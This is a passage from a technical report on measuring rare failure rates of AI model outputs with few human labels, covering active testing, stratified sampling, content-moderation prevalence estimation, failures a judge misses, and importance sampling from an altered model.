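A model judge is more useful for choosing which outputs people label than for correcting the final estimate. In the pool of a million outputs with 100 failures, about one in 110 of the outputs that the judge flags is a failure, compared with one in 99,000 of the rest. If people label a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the rest, and the developer corrects for this, the estimated failure rate can be as precise as if people had labeled six times as many randomly chosen outputs.

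### Active testing

Picking outputs for labelling with unequal, known probabilities is called active testing. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, set out the method for machine-learning models:

1. The developer collects a pool of N unlabelled outputs.
2. A surrogate model predicts the loss of each output. The loss is whatever quantity the developer wants to average. Here it is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable output, so the expected loss is the probability of failure.
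3. The developer converts the predictions into selection probabilities, which are higher for outputs with a higher expected loss.
4. A computer draws one output with these probabilities, and a person labels it.
5. The developer may retrain the surrogate on the new label. Drawing and labelling continue until the budget of M labels runs out.
6. The developer weights each loss to undo the unequal selection, and averages the results.

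Without the last step, the estimate is biased. Suppose people label 10,000 outputs from the pool, 2,300 flagged and 7,700 unflagged. They will find about 21 failures, a share of 0.0021, which is 21 times the true rate. This unweighted share is too high because the sample contains a much higher proportion of flagged outputs than the pool does, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same problem.

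With a single label, if the computer picked the output from a pool of N with probability q, the developer divides its loss by Nq, so an output with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much. With many labels, the correction is more complicated because nobody needs to label the same output twice, so the pool shrinks and the probabilities change after every pick.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solve this by making a separate estimate at every step. They divide the newest loss by Nq, which estimates the contribution of all the outputs that were still unlabelled, and add the losses already known, divided by N. Each of these estimates is unbiased, and so is their average. But a plain average of them gives early labels more weight than late ones. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, combines the steps in different proportions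 to remove this imbalance:

estimate = (1/M) · Σ v_m · L_m,

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1].

Here L_m is the loss of the m-th output that people label, and q_m is the probability of selecting it at that step. The average weight is 1 at every position. If every remaining output is equally likely to be selected, all the weights are 1 and LURE is the ordinary average. In the example with 2,300 flagged outputs, a flagged output has a weight of about 0.05 and an unflagged one about 1.3.

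LURE is unbiased however poor the surrogate is, provided that every output has some chance of selection. If some outputs have no chance, the estimate leaves out their failures. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally picking outputs uniformly at random. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum selection probability for every item, which also prevents very large weights.

### How strongly to favour suspicious outputs

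If the developer already knew every loss, it would do best to pick each output with probability proportional to its loss. Every draw would then give the same value of loss divided by Nq, so one label would be enough to calculate the exact rate. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment that let the selection use the true answers. In practice the losses are unknown, so they recommend a probability proportional to the expected loss predicted by the surrogate.

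This works badly for rare failures that the surrogate can't identify with confidence. Let g be an output's probability of failure according to a well-calibrated surrogate. For n draws from a very large pool, the variance of the weighted estimate is

(1/n) · [Σ g/(N² · q) − p²],

where the sum runs over the pool. If q is proportional to g, the sum equals p and the variance is p(1 − p)/n, exactly the same as for random sampling. All the effort of selecting suspicious outputs brings no gain in precision.

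In the running example, this rule would assign 9,000 of the 10,000 labels to flagged outputs and only 1,000 to the rest. Those 1,000 unflagged outputs have a 1% chance of including a failure. If one is included, its large weight raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

The variance is lowest when q is proportional to the square root of g. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) derives a closely related rule that is almost the same when failures are rare. Liu gives the square-root rule for measuring rule-breaking videos on YouTube. The table compares the rules for 10,000 labels, assuming a very large pool with the same proportions as the running example.

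| Probability of selection | Labels on flagged outputs | Failures found on average | Random labels giving the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all outputs | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to the probability of failure | 9,000 | 80 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to its square root | 2,300 | 21 | 60,000 |

With the square-root rule, estimating the failure rate to within 20% takes about 161,000 labels instead of 960,000. More than three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the ten failures the judge missed. When a surrogate's predictions have no uncertainty, g is always 0 or 1, and the two unequal rules are identical.

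Finding many failures and measuring their rate are different goals. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It misclassified about 11% of a collection of 50,000 reviews. In a sample of 200, random sampling found about 22 errors, while a method that favoured reviews the model classified with low confidence found 79. Yet random sampling was still among the most accurate ways to estimate the error rate. A developer who wants examples of failures to fix should favour outputs that are likely to be wrong more strongly than one who wants to know how common failures are.

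### Separate samples from separate groups

Stratified sampling achieves much the same result without a separate weight for every label. The developer divides the pool into strata, such as flagged and unflagged outputs, and people label a random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h outputs, the estimate is

Σ (N_h/N) · (share of failures among the labels from stratum h).

The number of labels for each stratum should depend on its size and on how much the loss varies within it. Neyman allocation makes the number proportional to N_h · σ_h, where N_h is the number of outputs in the stratum and σ_h is the standard deviation of their loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, σ_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of the stratum's outputs that are failures.

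| Stratum | Outputs | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Share of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,089 | 0.094 | 949 | 23% |
| Unflagged | 989,911 | 0.0032 | 3,146 | 77% |

With 10,000 labels, people would typically find 21 failures among 2,300 flagged outputs and none among 7,700 unflagged ones. The estimate is then 0.0101 · 21/2,300, or about 0.000092. The gain over random sampling is sixfold, the same as with the square-root rule, because σ_h nearly equals √p_h when failures are rare.

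Almost all of the gain from dividing the pool into strata comes from labelling flagged outputs at about 30 times the rate of unflagged ones. If each stratum received labels in proportion to its size, the saving would be only 0.8%, the same as from using the tuned correction to add the judge's verdicts to a random sample.

Neyman allocation requires knowing the failure rate in each stratum, which the developer is trying to find out. The developer can guess these rates from earlier labels or a surrogate's predictions. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The guess need not be very good, since splitting the 10,000 labels equally between flagged and unflagged outputs would still give the same precision as labeling about 46,000 outputs chosen at random.

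### Tests on images and text

Kossen and colleagues used image classifiers in their first experiments. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object.

The results depended heavily on the surrogate. The easiest choice is the tested model itself, whose uncertainty then determines which images people label. With one classifier trained on only 250 images of clothing, this was worse than random sampling, because the model was confident about some of its mistakes and the selection rarely picked them. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a simpler kind of classifier. It was at most slightly better at classifying the images, but it made different mistakes. Sawade and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness with a classifier known for extreme overconfidence,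 where random sampling also gave better estimates.

In the image experiments, the surrogate was often retrained as new labels came in, which could take a lot of computation with language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead use an existing language model as the surrogate. They put a few labelled examples in its prompt and leave it unchanged for the rest of the test.

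The experiments tested Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 4B. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, distinguished subjective sentences from objective ones, detected hate speech, and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The pools held between 2,200 and 10,000 items, and the main comparison used up to 400 labels. The loss was higher when the model gave the correct answer less probability, so confident errors counted more than hesitant ones. The selection favoured items on which the surrogate and the tested model disagreed.

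Active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%, and sometimes by as much as 80%. The median reduction in the main comparison was 32%. Because this is a squared error, the reduction is equivalent to having about one and a half times as many labels. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter model. The method also worked when the researchers chose items using only the surrogate's predictions, so a developer can run the larger model on just the selected inputs. On MMLU, a harder task for the surrogates, the advantage disappeared in the most difficult setting.

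Berrada and colleagues also estimate the likely size of the error from a single test, by resampling the weighted losses many times and measuring how much the average varies. Their 95% intervals for the size of the estimation error, rather than for the model's average loss, contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. With yes-or-no labels, the estimated error would be zero whenever a sample contained no failures, as with the normal interval.

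### When one wrong label dominates

Active testing did badly in one case because some of the dataset's labels were wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model was serving as the surrogate for a test of itself on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest losses for the tested model were mislabelled. The estimates improved when they removed these reviews, and the problem disappeared when they removed all 136 reviews with losses above a lower threshold, of which 67% were mislabelled.

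The smaller surrogate did not have this problem on the same reviews. A likely explanation is that the large model was confident, and correct, about the mislabelled reviews, so the selection rarely picked them. When it did pick one, a very high loss was multiplied by a very high weight, and that one wrong label could dominate the estimate.

Wrong labels bias the estimate as much, on average, with stratified sampling as with random sampling. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, labellers would report about 8 false alarms among the 7,700 unflagged outputs in the stratified sample, and each would count 30 times as much as a failure among the flagged outputs. Re-checking the reported failures, about 31 in this example, again removes most of the bias.

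### Longer answers

The tasks in those experiments have a few fixed answers, but chatbots write free text. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of adapting LURE to free text. With 100 labels, neither did better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks.

The first adaptation used the surrogate's average uncertainty about each word, or part of a word, it wrote. This measure mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing, so it can be high even when all the likely wordings give the same answer. The second used semantic entropy. The surrogate answers the same question ten times, a program groups answers with the same meaning, and the entropy is high if the answers are spread over many groups.

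Liu and colleagues blame the weights, since the second measure failed too. When the surrogate assigns high confidence to its answer on an item that the tested model gets wrong, LURE rarely selects that item and gives it a very large weight when it does. They describe such mismatches as systematic. The strength of the selection may also have contributed, because even a perfectly calibrated surrogate gives no advantage if the selection too strongly favours items rated as likely errors.

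Their own method divides the questions into five strata by semantic entropy, one of them for questions on which all ten answers agree. It then uses an approximation to Neyman allocation, with the surrogate's agreement with itself in place of the unknown standard deviation:

labels for stratum h ∝ N_h · (√(c_h(1 − c_h)) + 0.75).

Here c_h is the average share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group. The experiments covered Qwen and GPT-5.4 models answering questions about general knowledge, graduate-level science and images. The method saved 22.9% of the labels on average, and with 70 labels it reduced the squared error by up to 28%.

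The constant 0.75 protects against overconfident surrogates, but it also keeps the selection close to random. The square root is at most 0.5, so no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as any other. That limit seems sensible when a model gets many questions wrong. In the running example, however, using the same constant with the true standard deviations instead of the approximation would save only about 10%, compared with 83% for Neyman allocation.

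LURE can still work on question answering with a better signal for choosing questions. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false statements based on the model's second choice of answer. Across three sets of medical and science questions, its best selection rule reduced the estimation error by about 40% compared with random sampling. Selecting questions by the model's own uncertainty nearly doubled the error. Liu and colleagues object that judging a statement true or false is a different task from writing an answer.

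These experiments all measured common errors, mostly on datasets that were already labelled. The spam filter that Sawade and colleagues tested was wrong on about 2.5% of emails, and 70 selected emails gave an estimate about as accurate as 200 random ones. A failure rate of 0.0001 is about 250 times lower. With 400 labels, the largest budget in the main tests by Berrada and colleagues, even the best allocation in the running example would find less than one failure on average. The reported savings of 20% to 50% are therefore a poor guide to the savings when failures are rare. The possible savings are larger, because random sampling is so inefficient, but they are also harder to get.

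### Matching records

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) ran experiments much closer to the right range in *Needle in a Haystack*, on what they call extreme class imbalance. Four of their seven datasets came from record linkage, where a program decides whether two database entries refer to the same thing, such as one product listed by two shops. Nearly all pairs refer to different things. The largest pool had 676,267 pairs, of which about one in 3,400 was a real match.

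Their method first sorts the pairs into 256 groups by the classifier's score. After each batch of labels, it updates its estimate of the share of matches in each group and changes the selection probabilities accordingly. Each label keeps the weight based on its pair's selection probability when it was chosen, so later changes don't invalidate it. Each group's estimate also uses labels from groups with similar scores, which helps when most groups have very few labels.

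The main results concern the F1 score, which combines the share of real matches that a classifier finds with the share of its reported matches that are real. On one dataset of product listings, the squared error of random sampling was at least ten times that of methods that were more likely to choose some pairs than others. On datasets where the classifier's scores were accurate, a fixed selection rule based on those scores did about as well as methods that learned from the labels.

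Marchant and Rubinstein also explain why random sampling can be adequate for one evaluation and impractical for another. The number of labels needed to estimate a classifier's overall accuracy to within one percentage point does not grow as matches become rarer. But the number needed to estimate the share of real matches the classifier finds grows in inverse proportion to how often matches occur, because only the matches are informative. Measuring a very low failure rate resembles the second task, since an error of one percentage point would be 100 times a failure rate of 0.01%.

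The labels came from existing datasets, as in the language-model experiments. Judging whether two listings describe the same camera is also easier than judging whether medical advice is dangerous.

### Rule-breaking videos and posts

Online platforms have the most practical experience measuring rare failures that take judgment to identify. When they estimate what share of their content breaks their rules, they use a classifier's score only to choose which items to review. People or a carefully checked model then decide whether each item breaks the rules, and the platforms weight those decisions to correct for how they selected the items.

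YouTube's classifiers score every video, but Liu warns against treating a score as the probability of a violation. Engineers often train such classifiers on data in which violations are much more common than in reality, which makes the scores too high. YouTube can use past reviews to work out what share of videos with a given score broke the rules, then use the square root of that share to select videos.

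Those past reviews contain few violations among low-scoring videos. If a range of scores has none, a naive calculation gives that range a probability of zero, and reviewers would never see a video from it again. Uploaders can also learn to evade the classifier. Liu's remedy is to mix the two kinds of selection, drawing 10% to 50% of the sample by ordinary random sampling. If the random part is 10%, no video can have a weight above 10.

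The combined method more than tripled the number of violations in YouTube's samples and made the confidence intervals over 30% narrower. Random sampling would need about twice as many reviews to narrow them as much. Precision again increased less than the number of violations found, because each violation from the favoured group has a lower weight.

In a simulation resembling YouTube's data, the usual normal confidence intervals were unreliable until the sample reached about 100,000 videos. The problem is often in the low-scoring group, because sampling more of the suspicious videos leaves even fewer violations to count there. In a simpler example with 1,000 reviews, samples with no violations in that group gave a standard error 40% too small on average. For YouTube, Liu prefers a version of Wilson's interval adapted to strata, and advises using only a few strata so that each contains some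 violations.

Slow reviews can also distort the rate. If violations take longer to confirm than harmless videos, a rate calculated before the reviews are finished will be too low. If reviewers start with the highest scores, the missing reviews will mostly be of low-scoring videos. Dividing by the number of completed reviews in each stratum corrects for the review order, but not for violations taking longer to confirm.

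Pinterest runs a similar system every day, with a language model as the main labeller. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views, not posts, that go to content against the rules, because one harmful post may reach nobody or a million people. The chance of selecting a post is proportional to

views · (score^γ + ε),

where γ controls how strongly the score affects the selection and the small constant ε gives every post some chance. With γ set to 1, samples in three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. The daily budget is between 10,000 and 100,000 labels per area. Before using the model's labels for a new policy, Pinterest compares its results with the majority vote of three people, and it continues to send a random part of each sample to human reviewers.

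A simulation in the same paper shows that selecting too strongly makes the estimates less precise. About 0.5% of the simulated posts broke the rules, and each test used 10,000 labels. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower, which would otherwise have taken about 3.4 times as many labels. At γ = 2, the interval was another 15% narrower than at γ = 1. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample consisted of violations, but the interval was almost three times as wide as at γ = 1, and wider than with no scores, because a few posts with very large weights dominated every estimate. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

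In tests of an outdated classifier, the estimates stayed unbiased as its scores grew less informative, but the intervals became 27% and then 63% wider. The lack of bias is an advantage over reusing a judge's old error rates on a new model. A developer can keep using the same judge to choose outputs from a new version, as long as people label a fresh sample.

Pinterest keeps its rates confidential, so it is unclear whether any are as low as one in 10,000. Meta has released an open-source program for the same kind of sampling and publishes regular reports on rule-breaking content. For some of the rarest categories, such as terrorism, its samples have contained too few violations for a reliable estimate, so it has published only an upper limit, for example no more than 5 views in 10,000. By the rule of three, a random sample would need about 6,000 views without a violation to support that limit.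 Choosing views by score can't reduce that sample size much, because the limit must also cover violations among low-scoring views.

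## Failures that the selection method misses

In the running example, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures. The other ten are among the 989,911 outputs it does not flag. These ten limit how much human effort selective labelling can save, and a developer learns less about them than about the flagged failures.

### The sixfold gain and its ceiling

Let W be the share of the pool in a stratum and σ the standard deviation of its labels. With Neyman allocation, the variance of the estimate from n labels is

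(1/n) · (Σ W · σ)².

For the flagged outputs, W · σ is 0.0101 · 0.0940, or 0.00095. For the unflagged outputs, it is 0.990 · 0.00318, or 0.00315. The sum is about 0.0041, and its square is 0.0000168. The corresponding figure for random sampling is 0.0001, so the variance falls to about a sixth. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls from 0.0001 to 0.000041.

Now suppose the developer already knew the failure rate of the flagged outputs exactly and could spend all n labels on the rest. If the judge misses a share m of the failures, the missed ones make up m · p of the pool, and sampling them contributes a variance of about

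W · m · p/n,

where W is the unflagged share. Random sampling has a variance of about p/n. Since W is close to 1, no division of labels between the two strata can gain more than about 1/m, which is tenfold here. The table shows the gain with ideal allocation for several judges.

| Share of failures missed | Gain with 10,000 flags per million | Gain with 1,000 flags per million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
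| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 1% | 25 | 59 | 100 |

Reducing missed failures helps more than reducing false alarms. If a looser threshold flagged 50,000 outputs instead of 10,000 but missed only one failure, the gain would rise from sixfold to nearly tenfold. A developer who can adjust the judge should therefore tolerate many more false alarms than if the judge's verdicts were final.

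Better allocation can't make up for strata that separate the failures poorly. In one set of experiments by Liu and colleagues, the average squared error with the approximate allocation was 83.7% of the error with random sampling. An ideal allocation, which used the true standard deviations, only reduced this to 82.8%.

### What a clean sample leaves open

With 10,000 labels, people typically read 7,700 unflagged outputs and find no failures. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.00039 among all the unflagged outputs, so the judge could have missed about 385 failures instead of ten.

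Adding the roughly 92 failures estimated among the flagged outputs gives an upper bound of about 0.00048 on the overall failure rate. A random sample of 10,000 outputs with one failure gives 0.00047. Using the judge therefore makes the estimate as precise as one from 60,000 random labels but doesn't lower the upper bound. The sixfold gain in precision is calculated for a judge that misses ten failures, and the developer doesn't know how many the judge misses.

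Showing that the unflagged rate is below 0.00001, or about ten failures in the pool, requires labeling about 300,000 unflagged outputs and finding no failures. This judge would probably not pass, because its unflagged rate is just above that limit and a sample of that size would contain three failures on average. If it missed only one failure in the pool, it would pass about 74% of the time. Reading all 10,089 flagged outputs would establish that the pool contains at least 90 failures, but not how many more there are.

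Testing the judge on known failures takes nearly as many labels, because they have to be a random sample of the model's failures. If the judge flags all of 29 such failures, its sensitivity is at least 90% with 95% confidence, and 90 failures among the flagged outputs would then imply at most 100 in total. But at a failure rate of 0.0001, collecting 29 failures by random sampling takes about 290,000 labels. The two tests are almost identical, since both require a large random sample in which the judge has missed nothing. Failures from users' complaints or a deliberate search take less work to collect, but they may be easier to recognise than the ones the judge misses.

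### One failure that counts as 129

Each of the 7,700 unflagged labels stands for about 129 outputs, so a single failure among them raises the estimate from about 0.00009 to 0.00022. This happens in about 7.5% of samples. In the other 92.5%, the estimate is on average 10% too low because it leaves out the ten missed failures. These errors cancel over many samples, but a developer usually draws only one.

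The confidence interval does not reveal that the judge missed failures. With 21 failures among 2,300 flagged labels and none among the unflagged ones, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.00002, half the true standard error, and an interval from 0.00005 to 0.00013. That interval happens to contain the true rate of 0.0001. Suppose the judge had missed 100 failures instead of ten, making the true rate 0.00019. The unflagged sample would still contain no failures 46% of the time, and the developer would then typically report much the same interval, which would no longer contain the true rate. If a failure did appear in that sample, the interval would become more than six times as wide.

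The bootstrap has the same weakness, because if the labeled sample contains no unflagged failures, no resample will either. Dobi and colleagues use the bootstrap at Pinterest and also check whether an estimate depends on a few heavily weighted violations. When a rate changes suddenly, they relabel the same sample and send the most influential violations to experts before accepting the change.

If the experts confirm such a failure, the developer shouldn't discard it as an outlier, because the estimate is unbiased only if the failure is counted with its full weight. The developer also shouldn't label more outputs only when a failure turns up, for the same reason that it shouldn't extend a test the model has just failed.

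Pinterest also monitors the effective sample size, a standard measure of how much unequal weights reduce precision. It can be misleading for rare failures because it accounts for the weights but not for where the failures are. In the running example, it is about 7,900 for 10,000 labels, which would mean that selecting by the judge's flags made the labels less useful, but the estimate is as precise as one from 60,000 random labels. When Dobi and colleagues tested an outdated classifier, the effective sample size hardly changed even as the intervals widened, so Pinterest tracks the number of violations as well.

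### People whom a questionnaire clears

Psychiatric researchers have long used the same design. They give everyone a short questionnaire and then interview a larger share of the people with high scores. Dunn, Pickles and colleagues (1999), in *Two-phase epidemiological surveys in psychiatric research*, warn against interviewing none of the people who score zero and assuming that they are healthy. They accept this only where outside evidence supports the assumption. Otherwise, they want enough interviews with low scorers to estimate the rate of illness among them reliably.

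In a survey in Verona, 27 of the 60 interviewed people with low questionnaire scores had a psychiatric disorder. Each of the 60 represented about 17 others like them, so more than half of all the estimated cases came from the low-scoring group. A researcher who had trusted the questionnaire would have missed these cases. Psychiatric disorders were common in that survey, with an overall rate of 56%, so the proportion missed would not carry over to rare failures.

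Software can also make an interval too narrow. For the same survey, one statistics program gave a 95% interval of 47% to 64%, while another gave 53% to 58% because it treated a weight of 17 as 17 separate interviews. In the running example, that mistake would count 7,700 clean labels as 990,000 and lower the upper bound on the unflagged rate from 0.00039 to 0.000003.

### If a signal finds the mistakes, why not add it to the filter?

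A second classifier can help people search the outputs that the first one let through. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tried this on a filter that removed internet comments containing any of ten keywords. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To measure that 33%, they had to estimate the share of toxic comments among those the filter had passed, which was 4.1%.

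Wei and colleagues used a small neural network to sort the passed comments into strata, which reduced the number of labels needed by up to half compared with random sampling. When toxic comments were rarer, using more strata did not help because each stratum had too few labels to show how its results varied.

The neural network would have made a better filter than the keywords. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research turned this observation into a general argument in 2021, while working on the injury filter. *Redwood Research's current project* calls it "kind of a no-free-lunch theorem", but it is an informal argument, not a proof.

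1. A filter accepts some outputs, and a few of these are failures.
2. To find them with fewer labels than random sampling needs, the developer must have a signal, such as another model's score, that is higher for these failures than for other accepted outputs.
3. The developer can compute the same signal when the system is in use and let the filter reject outputs with a high value.
4. The improved filter no longer makes the mistakes that the signal finds. To find the remaining ones, the developer needs another signal or has to label at random.

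Step 2 only defines what it means for a selection method to beat chance. Step 3 covers more signals than one might expect, including how many continuations the filter has already rejected. If it has rejected 99 continuations of a story and accepted the hundredth, for example, the hundredth is probably more suspect than usual. The number of rejections seems like a good signal for choosing snippets to label, though Shlegeris points out that a filter can also count its rejections and become stricter as they accumulate.

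Shlegeris notes an exception to step 4. Suppose a filter accepts only outputs that it rates at least 99% likely to be safe. If its ratings are accurate, outputs rated 99.1% safe are failures nine times as often as those rated 99.9%. Labelling the accepted outputs closest to the threshold will therefore find more failures. Raising the threshold to reject every slightly doubtful output would lose too many good ones.

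The exception helps less with estimating a rate. Suppose that in the running example, half of the ten missed failures are among the 50,000 unflagged outputs closest to the judge's threshold. Making those outputs a third stratum raises the gain over random sampling from 6.0 to 7.6. The other five missed failures, which are farther from the threshold, now limit the gain.

Some of the missed failures may be mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. One of Redwood's early classifiers accepted a continuation in which the narrator, running across a room with a baby, says "I dropped my baby as I ran." If a classifier has not learned that dropping a baby injures it, the sentence's score may be far from the threshold.

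### When the signal can't go into the filter

The argument depends largely on whether step 3 is practical. Shlegeris concedes that running several models together would cost too much in deployment, but he argues that the core of the problem is then probably solved, because the remaining task is to train a single model to imitate the group. If the single model can't learn everything the group detects, the group's signal is still useful for choosing outputs to label. The cost may be acceptable for measurement, because an evaluator runs the extra models once on a million outputs, whereas a service with ten million outputs a day would have to run them on every one.

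A signal can also raise too many false alarms to serve as a filter. Rejecting every answer flagged by the judge in the running example would stop about 111 good answers for every bad one. A story generator can try again after a rejection, but someone with an urgent medical question may get no answer. The same flags are still very useful for choosing outputs to label.

Some evidence of failure appears only after the model has answered, such as a complaint or a later message saying that the advice made someone ill, so a filter that runs when the model answers can't use it. This evidence is also incomplete. Dobi and colleagues note that users under-report many harms and don't report content they were looking for, and at Pinterest the measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports. Complaints can still guide which outputs are selected for labelling, provided that outputs without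 complaints also have a known chance of being labelled.

Finally, the model or filter may not be about to change. An outside evaluator who measures a released product has no filter to improve. Wei and colleagues saved labels that anyone measuring the keyword filter as it stood would have needed, even though the filter's owner could have replaced it with the neural network. If the owner did so, the next measurement would need a different signal to save as many labels.

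These replies weaken Shlegeris's argument as an objection to selective labelling, but not as a warning about the result. A developer can combine every practical signal into one judge, and m is then the share of failures that this judge misses. Developers can't estimate m from the signals alone; they also need human labels on outputs that none of the signals selected.

### Searching and surveying

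Finding failures and estimating their rate can call for opposite choices, even when choosing a single item to label. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) defines both aims mathematically. In active search, the value of a set of labels is the number of targets found. In active surveying, it is the negative of the remaining variance in the estimated number of targets, so lower variance is better.

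One of their examples has three items, two of which are known to have the same label. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both of these are failures and a 50% chance that the third item, which is independent of them, is a failure. If only one more item can be labelled, a search for failures should pick the third, because it is the most likely to be a failure. A survey estimating the total number of failures should pick one of the pair, because that label settles both items, and the pair contributes 0.96 to the variance of the total, compared with 0.25 for the third item.

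With two labels, the search should also start with the pair. If the first item in the pair is a failure, the second is certain to be one too. If not, the second label can go to the third item. This finds 1.1 failures on average, compared with 0.9 for starting with the third item. Garnett and colleagues prove that looking further ahead can improve a search by any factor, although the proof uses examples chosen to make the difference as large as possible.

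In the running example, a search that used all 10,000 labels on flagged outputs would find 89 failures, compared with 21 for the best allocation for estimating the rate. But the search would give no information about the unflagged outputs.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured the difference on language models. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, were given 5,694 risky requests from the AIRBench benchmark. Each request received five answers in one run and 150 in a separate run, and another model judged the answers.

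| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per request | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per request | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with an unsafe answer, 5 each | 771 | 84 |
| Requests with an unsafe answer, 150 each | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra answers hardly changed the estimated failure rate but revealed two to three times as many requests that could cause a failure. A request that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of producing five good answers, so a test of five answers often misses it. The average is still right because other requests with the same failure rate happen to fail during the test, which offsets the missed failures.

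Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier to predict which of the apparently safe requests deserved more testing. It learned from the results of the five-answer run, using the wording and meaning of each request, and ranked requests it had not seen in training. For Qwen, 201 of the 493 requests in the top tenth produced an unsafe answer in the longer run. These were 25.4% of all the hidden failures, while a random tenth would be expected to contain 10%. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7% of the hidden failures. Choosing the requests most similar to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well, finding 2.4 times as many hidden failures as chance for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma.

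The count of hidden failures is less certain than the ranking because it depends on the judge. On 200 answers, the judge agreed with one of the researchers 80% of the time. About half of those answers were failures, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the judge raises false alarms when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged just 0.1% of good answers, independently each time, about 14% of perfectly safe requests would appear to fail at least once in 150 tries. In the experiment, 16% of Qwen's apparently safe requests did so.

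Broadwater and Broadwater caution that the failure rate among the selected requests is not the rate for all requests, and that a low score does not show that a request is safe. Three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of requests by score. A ranking of that quality is useful for finding failures, but it would do little to reduce the number of labels needed to estimate a very low failure rate. If it placed a quarter of the failures in the top tenth of a pool, even ideal allocation would save only about 4% of the labels.

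Medical statisticians reached a similar view of screening. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) argues that screening before diagnosis is not necessarily an efficient way to estimate how common a disease is. It may still be worthwhile if researchers also need patients for a second study, or if it finds people who can be treated. Dunn and colleagues add that screening becomes more efficient as the disease becomes rarer, and is unlikely to be worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as the diagnosis. Here the failures are rare and a model judge is cheap compared with human review, so the share of failures that the judge misses matters most.

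## Raising the failure rate and correcting for it

Selective labelling can find only the failures already in the pool. If a million outputs contain 100 failures, people will find at most 100, however well the judge chooses which outputs they label. Importance sampling avoids this limit by drawing outputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and reweighting each one to estimate the original failure rate. With language models, the new distribution usually comes from a version of the model altered to fail more often.

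### Reweighting an altered model's outputs

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable. Then

p = Σ P(y) · h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y).

The first sum is the ordinary failure rate. The second is an average over the altered model's outputs, in which each failure is weighted by P(y)/Q(y). A developer can draw n outputs from the altered model, have people label them, add up the weights of the failures and divide by n. The estimate is unbiased if the altered model has some chance of producing every failure that the original can produce. Statisticians call Q the proposal distribution.

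The developer can calculate the weights instead of estimating them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an output gives P(y) for one model and Q(y) for the other. The developer needs access to these probabilities for both models.

Suppose someone asks a model about taking two painkillers together, and the model can give two kinds of dangerous answer. For simplicity, each kind always has the same wording.

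| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 99.99% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Overstates the safe dose | 0.006% | 12% | 0.0005 |
| Denies a dangerous interaction | 0.004% | 8% | 0.0005 |

In 1,000 answers from the altered model, people find about 200 failures. Each failure is weighted by 0.0005, so the estimate is 200 · 0.0005/1,000, or 0.0001, which is the original model's failure rate. Estimating this rate to within 20% takes 384 labels, compared with 960,000 for random sampling from the original model.

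The same calculation works for a whole distribution of inputs. The developer draws inputs from the chosen distribution as usual and has the altered model answer each one once. The developer then computes each answer's weight by comparing how likely the two models were to give that answer to that input.

### The best proposal distribution

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model:

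Q*(y) = P(y) · h(y)/p.

Every output would then be a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single draw would give the true rate. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p and all the failures, but statisticians judge practical proposals against it.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts that correspond to the two properties of the ideal. Divided by p², the variance is

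(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

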